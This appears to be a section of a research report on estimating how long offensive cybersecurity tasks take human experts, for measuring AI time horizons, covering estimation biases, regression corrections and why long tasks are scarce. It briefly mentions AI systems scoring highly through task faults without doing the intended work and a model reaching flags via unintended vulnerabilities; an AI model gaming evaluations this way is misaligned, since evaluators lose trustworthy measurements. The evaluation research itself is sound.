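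Timing only a sample of tasks makes little sense when the long tasks are few and not very long. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its longer horizon estimates are based on six tasks of eight hours or more. Even if all six took 12 hours, three successful expert attempts at each would cost about $65,000 at $150 an hour and a 50% success rate, so an evaluator can afford to time them all. When tasks take 80 hours, timing a sample is often the only realistic choice, and the accuracy of the other task times then depends on how well experts can estimate them.

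## Task times estimated by experts without a timed run

When evaluators lack the resources to time every task, they ask experts to estimate how long the rest would take. AISI relies on estimates for nearly two-thirds of its narrow cyber suite, and METR for most of its longest tasks. An estimate takes an expert minutes or hours instead of days, and it can cover a task that nobody has finished. Its reliability depends on what the evaluator asked and what the expert saw before answering.

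### What the estimator sees and answers

The estimator first needs to know whose time to estimate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that METR's baseliners know less about a task's context than average employees do but are probably more skilled, which shortens their times. An estimator told only "a security expert" might imagine themselves, a colleague who does such work every day, or the best competitor they know.

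Next, the evaluator decides whether to show the expert the solution. An expert who sees only the task is in the same position as a solver, but may misjudge what the task involves. On the MOTP login page, for example, someone who found the leaked password but didn't know about the one-time code would think the job was nearly done. An expert who reads the solution sees every step, but not the searching needed to find those steps. The evaluator can get both estimates by having the expert study the task for 15 minutes and write down a time, then read the solution and write down a second one.

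The evaluator can get a range as well as a single figure by asking when one, five and nine out of ten experts would have solved the task. Suppose the answers are 4, 10 and 40 hours and solve times are lognormal. The first and last answers are then 2.56 standard deviations apart on the log scale, so σ = ln(40/4) ÷ 2.56 = 0.9. Answers of 8, 10 and 12 hours would imply a σ of only 0.16. The experts' times on the CorpoFeed challenge imply 0.74, so an estimator who gives such a narrow range is probably overconfident. The question also makes the estimator consider failure. If they think only four in ten experts would ever solve the task, they can say so, whereas "How long would it take?" assumes success.

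The evaluator then has to combine the several estimates for a task into one. An evaluator who summarises timed runs with the geometric mean should do the same with estimates, or the two kinds of task time will differ simply because they were averaged differently.

Asking more experts helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Let τ be the standard deviation of one expert's error on the log scale and ρ the correlation between two experts' errors. The average of k estimates then has a standard error of

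τ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Suppose the error in the natural log of each expert's estimate has a standard deviation of τ = 0.7, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. One estimate is then uncertain by a factor of 3.9 at the 95% level. Averaging three estimates reduces the factor to 3.1, and averaging ten reduces it to 2.8. No number of experts would bring it below 2.6, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. Experts who have all read the same tidy solution can make the same error, so their estimates can be wrong even when they agree closely.

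### Hindsight and dead ends

Once people know an answer, they tend to overestimate how easily they would have found it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Time estimates for hacking tasks seem especially prone to this because the finished attack is often very short. The solution to MOTP's second step is to send the value "true". An expert can read that in a second and may struggle to imagine the hour they would have spent trying to guess or intercept the code.

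People who know a task's solution can also overestimate its difficulty. The organisers of New York University's contest seem to have done this with one of their own challenges.

Solutions also leave out failed approaches. Suppose an attack has four steps of one hour each, and each step has three plausible approaches, of which one works. If each wrong approach takes an hour to rule out, a solver who tries them in random order loses an average of one hour per step. The attack then takes eight hours on average, twice as long as the steps in the solution.

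The omission could grow with the length of the attack. Peters suggests that one incorrect step in an exploit chain can make the whole attack fail, with little feedback about which step it was. If a mistake in step two shows up only in step six, the solver has to check all the steps between. The time lost then depends on how many steps separate the mistake from the symptom, which can't be many in a short task.

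*BRIDGE* tries to counter this when it has a language model estimate times for Cybench tasks. It tells the model that CTF challenges often have "rabbit holes that consume time" and asks for a breakdown of the total. A breakdown helps only if searching and failed attempts have their own entry. Otherwise the estimator adds up the steps of the solution and gets the same four hours. Routine interruptions, such as looking up forgotten commands, need an entry too.

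### Anchoring and compression

An expert who sees a number before estimating will probably stay too close to it (anchoring). Suppose an expert would have estimated 10 hours, but the evaluator first shows them a first-solve time of 25 minutes. If they move halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale, they answer about 2 hours. The evaluator may then treat the first-solve time and the estimate as two sources that roughly agree, even though the estimate was partly based on the first-solve time.

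General reference points can have the same effect. The instructions in *BRIDGE* give 5 to 10 hours for expert challenges with complex attack chains. Cybench's longest challenge, Robust CBC, has a recorded time of almost 25 hours, so a model that placed it in that range would estimate less than half the recorded time.

It is therefore better to collect the estimate before revealing any known time, and to keep both the original estimate and any revision. The recorded time can still expose mistakes. If an expert estimates 5 minutes for a challenge that the fastest of a thousand teams solved 40 minutes after its release, either the expert has missed something or every team started late. This check is less useful when the first solve came 25 hours after release, because the team may have slept for much of that time.

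Even without an anchor, estimates tend to bunch towards the middle, because an expert who isn't sure how hard a challenge is will fall back on how long such challenges usually take. Suppose the usual time is 2 hours, and uncertain experts again move their estimates halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale. A task that really takes 2 minutes then gets an estimate of 15 minutes, and one that takes 25 hours gets 7 hours. This can be sensible for each task separately, since a cautious guess limits the worst error, but it damages a suite meant to measure long tasks because it shortens the estimates for the longest tasks the most.

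### How Peters estimated times in 2025

Peters's first study had 552 tasks in five collections, and only the 40 from Cybench had times based on competition records. Peters estimated the times for the other 512, mostly with help from a language model.

He wrote one of the collections, CyBashBench, to cover terminal commands that take an expert 1 to 30 seconds. He timed himself doing some of the 200 tasks by hand and used those times to estimate the rest. He restricted the collection to commands that experts would plausibly type often, because very fast performance depends on practice.

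The 162 NL2Bash tasks ask the solver to turn a plain-English request into a command. Peters estimated times for a few of them by hand to use as anchors. He then had Claude 4 Opus estimate a subset of the others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process until every task had a time. He used the same procedure for 100 beginner challenges from InterCode-CTF and 50 university-level challenges from NYU CTF Bench, but with Cybench tasks as reference points. Cybench's first-solve times therefore influenced the times of up to 190 tasks, which make up more than a third of the total and include all of the long ones.

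Peters acknowledges the weakness of this method. He is a software engineer, not a security professional, and writes that he relied more heavily on AI as the tasks became longer and more complex. The longest tasks, where estimates could be off by the most hours, therefore received the least expert judgement. He had hoped to collect submission times from the websites of old competitions, but most of the pages had disappeared, and the creators of the CTF collections didn't reply.

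A language model may also have memorised published solutions to the tasks. Peters thinks it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data. Even if the evaluator shows a model only the task, hindsight could therefore affect its estimates as it could those of an expert who has read the solution, and the evaluator couldn't easily tell.

Peters also found that some tasks in existing benchmarks were impossible to solve. An estimator can give a plausible time for a broken task, particularly if they read the intended solution without running it. Someone should therefore run the solution before anyone estimates the time, even when no expert will do a timed attempt.

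### The Lyptus study with ten professionals

In November 2025, Peters announced a follow-up, led by Jack Payne, in which a paid security expert would estimate the task times. The plan doesn't specify whether the expert would see any known first-solve times before making the estimates.

They also planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, two collections based on vulnerabilities in real software, because all of the longer tasks in the first study were CTF challenges. This made expert judgement more important, because no teams had competed to solve the new tasks and so there were no first-solve times to compare with, as there are for CTF challenges.

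In spring 2026, Lyptus Research published the resulting study, which involved ten professionals instead of one. In *Import AI 452*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a new dataset of 291 tasks with "completion transcripts and time estimates calibrated by 10 offensive cybersecurity professionals". The Decoder mentions testing with the ten experts. Neither account separates the tasks that experts completed in timed runs from those whose times they only estimated.

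Other evidence suggests that the study used both methods. Lyptus Research advertised for people to contribute "real-world time data" by working on tasks matched to their skills, in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. But the experts can't have had time to do most of the long tasks. According to one summary of the study, the shortest CyberGym task takes an expert 2 hours 50 minutes. At the top advertised rate, Peters's payments to the experts would buy 100 hours, enough for one run each of about 35 tasks of that length and nothing from the other six collections. If all ten experts had each worked 30 hours, some of them as volunteers, that would still have allowed only about an hour for each of the 291 tasks.

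"Calibrated" could describe several procedures. The experts might have done timed runs of some tasks so that the researchers could correct the estimates for the rest. Or they might have reviewed existing estimates and changed those that looked wrong. That would add a second opinion, influenced by the earlier figures, but it would not measure how far off the estimates are, as timed runs would. Anyone using the 291 times needs to know which tasks had a timed run, how many people attempted each one, and what happened when a timed run and an estimate disagreed.

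### Why the Cybench range became narrower

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned web summary of the Lyptus study, gives the range of task times in each collection. The following table compares these ranges with those in Peters's first study.

| Collection | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
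| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | Not included | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Not included | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

Clark and The Decoder don't give these ranges, so readers should check them against the data Lyptus put on GitHub and Hugging Face before relying on them.

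If the figures are right, the longest Cybench task took about 750 times as long as the shortest in Peters's study but only 10 times as long in the Lyptus study. The simplest explanation is that the two studies used different tasks. The Lyptus study covered two more collections than Peters's but had 291 tasks instead of 552, so if 291 is its full count, it must have dropped at least 261 of the original tasks. Leaving out a few very easy challenges and a few very hard ones would narrow the range without changing any task's time. The published range may also exclude extremes, for instance by covering only the 5th to the 95th percentile.

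If the tasks are the same, the difference between the fastest team and a typical solver roughly explains the increase at the bottom of the range. The increase from 2 minutes to 37 is a factor of 19, and in the lognormal example with a σ of 1, the median team takes 20 times as long as the fastest of 500. A typical expert should be faster than the median team in an open competition, so the expected increase would be somewhat smaller.

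The decrease at the top is harder to accept. Suppose the team that first solved Robust CBC was 4.5 times as fast as the median expert, as in the example with ten serious attempts. For the median expert to need 6.3 hours, the team must have worked on the challenge for only about 1.4 of the 25 recorded hours, which seems unlikely for so hard a problem. A second Cybench task, in which the attacker tricks a key-storage service into granting administrator access, had a first-solve time of about 7.5 hours, also above the new maximum. Either the Lyptus range leaves these tasks out, or the experts' estimates for them were probably too low.

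The times in the two newest collections may also be compressed. The longest CVE-Bench task takes less than twice as long as the shortest. If one expert did each of two equally difficult tasks, a σ of 1 would mean that their times differed by a factor of at least 2.6 in half of such pairs. A whole collection of individually timed tasks would almost certainly spread over more than a factor of two, so these figures look like estimates, or averages that have lost much of the variation. Both are legitimate, but they can't show how much the tasks differ in length.

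### Putting estimates and measured times on one scale

To correct estimates with the help of tasks that also have a timed run, evaluators plot the measured times against the estimates, both as logarithms, and fit a straight line:

log(measured time) = a + b × log(estimate) + scatter

If the estimates are right on average, a is 0 and b is 1. If every estimate is too short by the same factor, a is above 0 and b is still 1. If the estimates bunch towards the middle, b rises above 1, because a small difference between two estimates corresponds to a larger difference in real time. Random errors in the estimates lower b.

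In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has both an estimated time and a measured time for each of eight tasks. Each measured time is the geometric mean of the times from three experts' runs.

| Estimate | Measured times |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes and 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 hour and 5 hours |
| 2 hours | 2 hours and 8 hours |
| 4 hours | 12 hours |

The best line, with times in hours, is

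corrected time = 1.95 × estimate^1.24

An untimed task estimated at 2 hours gets a corrected time of 4.6 hours. The eight tasks scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.81 in natural log units, so the correction is very uncertain. The 95% range for a timed run of that 2-hour task would be about half an hour to 41 hours.

Part of this scatter comes from noise in the measured times. If experts' times on a task have a σ of 1 log unit, an average of three runs is typically off by about 0.58 log units, which accounts for half of the variance around the line. The estimates therefore predict the true median better than the plot suggests.

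The corrected times also vary less than real ones because they all lie exactly on the line. The line accounts for 69% of the variance in the logarithms of the measured times, and the corrected times leave out the other 31%. If Lyptus's published times came from a similar fitted correction, the correction would have narrowed their ranges too.

To carry the error forward, the evaluator has to separate it into two parts. Each untimed task has its own error, which partly cancels when many tasks are combined. The line used to correct the estimates is also uncertain, and its error affects all the corrected tasks together. In the example, this shared error is a factor of 2.5 for tasks with estimates around 2 hours, however many such tasks the evaluator corrects.

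A simulation accounts for both parts. The evaluator draws eight tasks at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and fits a new line. For every untimed task, they take the corrected time from that line and add a random error of the usual size. They repeat this a thousand times and run the rest of the analysis, such as fitting an AI system's success curve, on each set of task times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimates contribute to the final uncertainty. Entering the corrected times only once, as though experts had measured them, would hide that uncertainty.

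The measured times must also describe the same thing as the estimates. If experts estimated one person's active time and the evaluator compares those estimates with first-solve times, the line will convert good estimates into the fastest team's elapsed time. Medians timed from first access, as in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, are closer to active times but still not the same.

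### When a correction from short tasks fails on long ones

None of the eight estimates in the example was longer than 4 hours. The line gives about 190 hours for an estimate of 40 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 7,800 hours. An evaluator who assumed that every estimate was too short by the same factor would multiply by 1.95 and get 78 hours. Both corrections are compatible with the eight tasks, but the first makes the task almost five working weeks long, and the second puts it just below the multi-week threshold.

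Even that wide range assumes that the line stays straight for long tasks, and it may not. Some of the time spent on a short task is fixed overhead. Suppose an expert estimates 5 minutes but takes 15, because they spend 10 minutes reading the instructions and finding out how to submit the flag. Tripling an 8-hour estimate for the same reason would add 16 hours to a task that needed perhaps 10 extra minutes. But time lost to dead ends may grow faster than the time the solution takes, which would make a correction based on short tasks too small for long ones, and which effect is stronger can't be determined from short tasks alone.

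Time limits can distort the fit even more. In the earlier example of an eight-hour limit, successful runs alone made tasks with true medians of 2, 10 and 40 hours appear to take 1.7, 3.9 and 5.2 hours. If the experts had estimated all three medians perfectly, the fitted line would have a slope of 0.38 and would reduce a perfect estimate of 80 hours to about 7. The evaluator would conclude that experts greatly overestimate long tasks, when the error was actually in the timed runs. The regression therefore has to include unfinished attempts as censored times.

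How times are estimated can also change between short and long tasks. Peters timed some terminal commands himself but relied on a language model for complex challenges. A correction learned from his one-second commands would reflect his own judgement, but the errors in the long estimates would come mostly from the model.

Evaluators can test a correction by fitting the line to the shorter half of the timed tasks and checking how far off its predictions are for the longer half. A line fitted on tasks under 2 hours that already fails at 8 hours has no value at 80. If it succeeds at 8 hours, that is encouraging, but using it at 80 is still a tenfold extrapolation, and only timed attempts at tasks near that length would show whether it holds.

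## Why few test tasks take an expert more than a day

Evaluators have hardly any tasks near 80 hours on which to test such a correction. Even 8-hour tasks are rare in their suites, and for most of those, no one has timed a human doing the task.

### How many long tasks the suites contain

In May 2026, AISI's narrow cyber suite had six tasks of at least 8 hours. The longest takes 12 hours, so none is a multi-day task. AISI has only a few timed expert runs for these six. Each task in the suite is a self-contained problem that tests a skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI comparison of several models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. If those 70 are the whole suite, about one task in twelve takes at least 8 hours.

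METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take an expert more than a day. Only five of those 31 have measured human times. Five tasks in the suite run 16 hours or longer, but they may not be the same five. The 31 also include software engineering and machine learning tasks, so the number of long hacking tasks is presumably smaller.

Most of METR's longer tasks come from its HCAST collection, which has 189 tasks in 78 families. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), at least one contractor succeeded at 110 of them. For the other 79, the length is a forecast by the task's creator or another author who knows the task.

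Two benchmarks from mid-2026 add difficult tasks but measure them in units other than human solve time. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel and V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The solver receives an input that triggers the vulnerability and has to develop it into a working exploit. Some of these tasks might well take an expert days, but the times in the main results are for AI agents, which had a two-hour limit.

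The security lab Irregular built the other benchmark, FrontierCyber, from real phones, databases, hosted services and live networks, without planting any weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), Irregular scores the difficulty of each challenge in advance, based on factors such as how many people have already examined the system and how many steps a working attack needs. The score is one of four bands, from "Easy" to "Elite", not a number of hours.

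AISI's cyber ranges come closer to multi-day tasks. AISI first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a corporate network, but later raised the figure to about 20 hours, which makes it a multi-day task. Neither figure comes from a timed run, and AISI left its ranges out of its time horizons because it had only two ranges. It has since built harder ones, including Zero Energy. Press reports on Zero Energy give running times for the AI models but no human solve time.

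### Why long tasks are scarce

Many public hacking tasks come from competitions that last a day or two, and the organisers write challenges that teams can solve in that time. In a 48-hour event, a team of five that sleeps at night has about 160 person-hours. If the event has 36 challenges, as NeuroGrid did, the team has about four and a half person-hours for each. A single 80-hour challenge would take half of the team's time.

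Organisers also want at least one team to solve each challenge. If none does, the challenge doesn't help rank the teams, and the organisers may not find out whether it was too hard or broken.

Until recently, evaluators had little use for longer tasks. In 2024, the models in *Cybench* couldn't, without hints, solve challenges that took people more than 11 minutes, so they would all have scored zero on a suite of week-long tasks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI first adapted public CTF challenges, then moved to its own ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic and rarely included defensive monitoring.

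Building such a range takes months. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and Irregular spent six on FrontierCyber. A range can also become outdated quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but a model solved it on the first try.

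Checking tasks is also a lot of work, even when they are short. When METR revised its suite of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, about a third in total. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error or an easy way for an AI system to get a high score without doing the intended work. Longer tasks have more places for such faults to occur. If each step of an attack has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a 32-step range has only a 52% chance of having none.

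Long tasks also have more possible shortcuts. An attack with four steps has six possible jumps past at least one of them, such as from the start to the end of step 2, or from the end of step 1 to the end of step 4. An attack with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 such jumps, which is 496 for a range with 32 steps. Most will be impossible in practice, but one that works can turn a 20-hour task into a 1-hour task.

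The misconfigured router in Zero Energy shows how hard it is to rule out shortcuts. AISI missed it even though the security company SpecterOps had helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security architecture, as Help Net Security reports. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models from starting positions outside and inside it. The network will then need a human solve time for each starting position.

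In tasks based on real software, a shortcut may be another genuine vulnerability. GPT-5.5 obtained the flag in 210 of the *ExploitGym* tasks, but in 90 it didn't use the intended vulnerability. Although those 90 flags were correct, a human's time for the intended exploit wouldn't measure the difficulty of what the model did. To identify such cases, Wang and colleagues had AI judges read the record of each successful run, and checked the judges against experts' verdicts on a sample of 59 runs.

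Finally, a long public task can become a short one when somebody publishes the solution. A write-up saves little time on a one-hour challenge, but if an attack took 40 hours to work out and a reader can follow the write-up in two, publication has removed 95% of the work. Losing even a few long tasks this way would weaken a suite that has only six. METR keeps tasks private and, when it tests openly available models, looks for hosting companies that don't retain the data it sends them. FrontierCyber uses real targets, so someone else may also find and publish the same vulnerability at any time.

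Evaluators can avoid leaked solutions by choosing tasks that nobody has solved, but then they can't be sure that a solution exists. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every *ExploitGym* task, because exploits are hard to write. They say this reduces the risk that models have seen the answers, but acknowledge that some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. An expert's failed 80-hour attempt at one of those doesn't show how long a solvable task takes.

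### Telling a long task from a slow one

Long tasks are meant to test whether someone can keep track of a complicated problem for days. Evaluators could make short tasks take that long by adding waiting time, repetitions of one simple step or a series of unrelated puzzles, but the slower tasks still wouldn't test this ability.

In an invented example, an expert takes 31 hours to get a protected file from a finance server in a simulated company network.

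| Work | Elapsed time | Active time |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the network | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Having a computer guess a password | 9 hours | 20 minutes |
| Trying the password by hand on 90 machines, at 4 minutes each | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Solving four separate puzzles, each of which gives part of an access code for the server | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Turning a limited account on the server into full control | 4 hours | 4 hours |
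| Total | 31 hours | 16.5 hours |

The evaluator can identify waiting by asking whether a faster computer would shorten the work. The scan and the password search would shrink to the 30 minutes the expert spends setting them up and reading the results. That leaves 16.5 hours, which is still just enough for a multi-day task.

Waiting can matter indirectly, because it increases the time lost to a mistake. An expert who chooses the wrong list of passwords loses nine hours, so they have reason to think carefully before starting. On a defended network, an attacker may also have to scan slowly to avoid notice. AISI's earlier ranges didn't penalize actions that would set off an alarm, so scanning slowly had no such advantage there.

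An evaluator can identify repetition by asking whether many people could do the work at once without talking to each other. In METR's example, searching for needles in a haystack of 10 million words isn't a long task because many people could each search a part. In the finance example, 90 people could each try the password on one of the 90 machines, finishing in four minutes. Counting this work as four minutes instead of six hours reduces the task to about 10.6 hours. The full six hours would count only if the expert learned something on each machine that they needed for the next.

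An evaluator can check whether a long task is really a series of separate tasks by giving each part to a new expert, who receives only the results of the earlier parts. If the new experts together take no longer than one person who does everything, the task is only as long as its longest part. Here, the only results an expert needs from earlier parts are a list of machines, a password and an access code. Each puzzle takes an hour and a half, and the last part takes four hours.

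The last part is harder to divide. Someone who takes over halfway through gets an unfinished exploit but doesn't know why the earlier versions crashed. If they need three hours for what would have taken the original expert two, the extra hour shows that the two halves are a single task. The 31-hour job therefore contains a 4-hour task and several shorter ones, all below the 8-hour threshold for a long task.

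The same test would be useful for The Last Ones. Its 32 steps average less than 40 minutes each by AISI's estimate. They must be done in order, but that alone doesn't show that they form one connected problem. If a new expert could start at step 16 with a few passwords and work as quickly as someone who had done the first 15 steps, the range would be closer to a series of short tasks.

Such a series can still be difficult to complete. A system that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, with no chance to retry, would finish all 32 steps only 19% of the time. The series tests how reliably the system does short tasks, which matters in a real attack but is different from handling one problem that takes 20 hours.

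*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines long tasks similarly, as those whose outcome depends on keeping track of earlier results, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. One of the V8 tasks in *ExploitGym* fits this description. GPT-5.4 began with a five-line program that crashed only a test version of V8. It found a variation that worked on the normal version and let it read a little memory that should have been off limits. It used what it read to build a way to read memory anywhere in the program, which revealed the addresses it needed to run its own command. It couldn't have prepared the later steps separately, because they relied on details of the program's memory that it discovered along the way.

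Connected work isn't necessarily long, and a long record doesn't always mean that the task required that much work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. To measure how long a task takes a human, the evaluator has to decide which failures count as part of the task. If most experts try the same plausible approach and have to abandon it, the time they lose is part of the difficulty, but an hour that one person loses to a mistyped address is not. Comparing several experts' records would help the evaluator tell these two kinds of failure apart.

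### Which long tasks get into a suite

A long task usually enters a test suite only if someone can build it, show that it can be solved and check the result. These requirements favour orderly tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than most real work. The tasks METR added in 2026 had first passed its quality checks. For *ExploitGym*, Wang and colleagues found 403 candidate V8 vulnerabilities but kept only the 185 they could validate.

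This selection is probably stronger for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose that half of all real operations are orderly and half are messy, whatever their length. Among one-hour tasks, an orderly one has a 95% chance of meeting each of the three requirements, and a messy one has an 80% chance. The suite's one-hour tasks will then be 63% orderly. If the chances fall to 80% for orderly 40-hour tasks and 30% for messy ones, the suite's 40-hour tasks will be 95% orderly. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, so a suite like this would make them look better at long operations than they are.

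Zero Energy is more realistic than most tests, but it still leaves out parts of a real company network. Help Net Security reports that the network is small and has no real users, no cloud identity services and none of the old systems that accumulate in a company. AISI also turned off a Windows security feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on the nested virtual machines that made up the range.

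Tests also end sooner than many real operations. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that some attackers gain access to a network months or years before they use it, while most simulated environments run for a fixed number of steps or until a set end point. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations was 14 days in 2025, although that includes idle time. A one-day test can't include a decision to wait for an administrator who is due to log in next week.

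Test tasks can also be harder than the real job, because builders try to close shortcuts that real companies leave open. Wang and colleagues observe that real software often has several flaws, many of which may be easier to exploit than the one the task builder intended. In Lin and colleagues' study, professionals got into servers on a university network with the default password. An attack that takes 20 hours on a carefully built range might take an afternoon at a company with the same equipment but weaker security practices.

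Evaluators can't measure these effects from the finished suite, because it doesn't contain the tasks they rejected. METR acknowledges that it updated its suite without rigid selection criteria and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It concludes that evaluators need to define which tasks they want to measure. For long hacking tasks, they could list real operations, try to build a test from each, and publish the list with the reason for every omission. Readers could then see whether the omitted operations were the ones that involved waiting, live defenders, or old and badly documented systems.

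## Building up the length of multi-week tasks from stages and work records

Few experts could spare the time to attempt multi-week operations from start to finish, even if a suite contained them. An evaluator can instead divide an operation into stages, time or estimate each stage, and add up the hours. Evaluators can also look at how long comparable work took professionals.

### AISI's hours for its ranges

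AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take an expert 14 hours in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), and later gave an estimate of 20. AISI warns that its experts' estimates for shorter tasks could be too high or too low. This presumably applies to its cyber ranges too, but its posts give no margin of error for the 20 hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), in a joint assessment of the model Kimi K3 with AISI, writes that the range "would take a human expert roughly 20 hours", without mentioning that this is an estimate.

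The hours are spread unevenly over the steps. Folkerts and colleagues report that the best AI run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which they equate to about 6 of the 14 hours. If the run completed the first 22 steps, those average about 16 minutes each and the last ten about 48. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores The Last Ones by the proportion of steps completed, which would give this run 69%, compared with about 43% if it were scored by hours.

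AISI doesn't explain in its later posts which steps account for the six hours added to the total. The same run completed 12 of 20 hours of work (60%) if all six hours belong to the first 22 steps, or 6 of 20 (30%) if they all belong to the last ten.

The paper's abstract gives no human hours for Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Multiplying the seven steps by the average time per step on The Last Ones would give 4.4 hours, but this assumes that a step takes the same amount of work on both ranges. The number of steps is a poor measure of length because it depends on where the designers drew the boundaries, and the AI results suggest that the work per step differs. Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but couldn't complete Cooling Tower, and AISI reports that it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, before the industrial equipment became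 the obstacle. A newer version of the model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Timing experts as they attempt The Last Ones would not be very expensive. At $150 an hour and a 50% success rate, three successful 20-hour runs would cost about $18,000. If the experts also noted when they finished each step, AISI would learn both how long the whole attack takes and how close the sum of its step estimates comes to that time.

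### Why the medians of stages don't add up

Adding up the median times for each stage can underestimate the median time for the whole operation, even when every stage median is correct. Suppose an operation has 20 stages, each with a median of 2 hours and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithms of the times. The medians sum to 40 hours. But if an expert's times on different stages are independent, the median for the whole operation is about 63 hours, and only about 4% of experts would finish within 40.

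The reason is that a slow stage costs more time than a fast one saves. An expert who is one standard deviation slow on a stage takes 5.4 hours, 3.4 more than the median. One who is equally fast takes 44 minutes and saves only 1.3 hours. Over 20 stages, almost everyone has several slow ones. The ordinary mean accounts for this:

mean time per stage = 2 × e^(1²/2) = 3.3 hours

Twenty stages therefore take 66 hours on average. The median total is slightly lower because a few experts are still very slow overall.

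The result changes if each expert is equally fast or slow, relative to the others, on all 20 stages. The median expert then takes 2 hours on each stage, so the median total is 40 hours. An expert who needs 5.4 hours for one stage needs 109 for the operation. Most groups of experts probably fall between these two cases, since general skill helps throughout but each stage also has its own surprises.

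| Share of variance due to the person | Median total | Standard deviation of the total's logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 hours | 0.3 |
| Half | 51 hours | 0.7 |
| All | 40 hours | 1.0 |

The mean is 66 hours in every row because the stage means sum to the mean of the total, however the stage times are related. An evaluator who has ordinary means for the stages can therefore add them, but the total will also be a mean. The longest tasks would then be on a different scale from shorter ones timed by METR's method, which takes geometric means that approximate medians.

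To get a median total, the evaluator can have the same experts do every stage, add up each expert's times and take the median of those sums. This needs no assumption about how the stage times are related, but each expert must be available for the whole operation, though they can spread the work out. If different people do each stage, the evaluator can't tell from their times whether someone who is slow at one stage is slow at the others, and can only report that the median is probably between 40 and 63 hours.

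The gap shrinks when experts' times vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the median total for independent stages is 45 hours, an eighth more than the sum of the medians.

Timing stages separately can also add work that the full operation doesn't contain, because every new expert has to read the instructions and get to know the network. If this takes ten minutes for each of 32 steps, it adds more than five hours, about a quarter of AISI's total for The Last Ones.

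### Finding the route between stages

When an expert is timed on one stage, the designer has already chosen a starting point that leads to the next stage, whereas an attacker has to find such points. AISI describes a real attack in which an ordinary user of a system could reach other users' work and data in five steps. Its engineers found the path "comprehensible but unintuitive", and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. Timing an expert on each step would measure the work of carrying out the steps, but not the work of discovering that they fit together.

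Dead ends can also span several stages. Ghanem, who has worked on the design of AISI's ranges, describes attacking a corporate network as an open-ended exploration in which an attacker may chain several vulnerabilities that lead nowhere. For example, an attacker might break into a machine, steal a password from it and use it to enter a part of the network that contains nothing useful. That attacker has completed three stages, none of them on the designer's list. An estimator who adds an allowance for failed attempts to each stage can still miss this detour, because every step in it succeeded.

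Attackers also return to earlier stages. In Ghanem's examples, a document on one part of the network explains how another part works, or a weakness found in one place is useful elsewhere. An attacker who overlooked the document has to go back for it. Suppose that at every stage after the first, the solver has a 10% chance of having to return to the previous stage and continue from there. They then go through about 25 stages on average to complete an operation of 20. If the chance is 30%, they go through about 47. More frequent backtracking can therefore nearly double the number of stages a solver goes through, without any change in how long each stage takes the first time. The hours would increase by less, because repeating a stage is usually faster.

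Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a system for scoring the difficulty of cyber operations, deals with planning separately. Evaluators give each step a score, usually between 0 and 10, with higher points representing much larger increases in difficulty than lower ones. They then combine the scores of n steps, s₁ to sₙ, with a score for planning and coordination, P:

total = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

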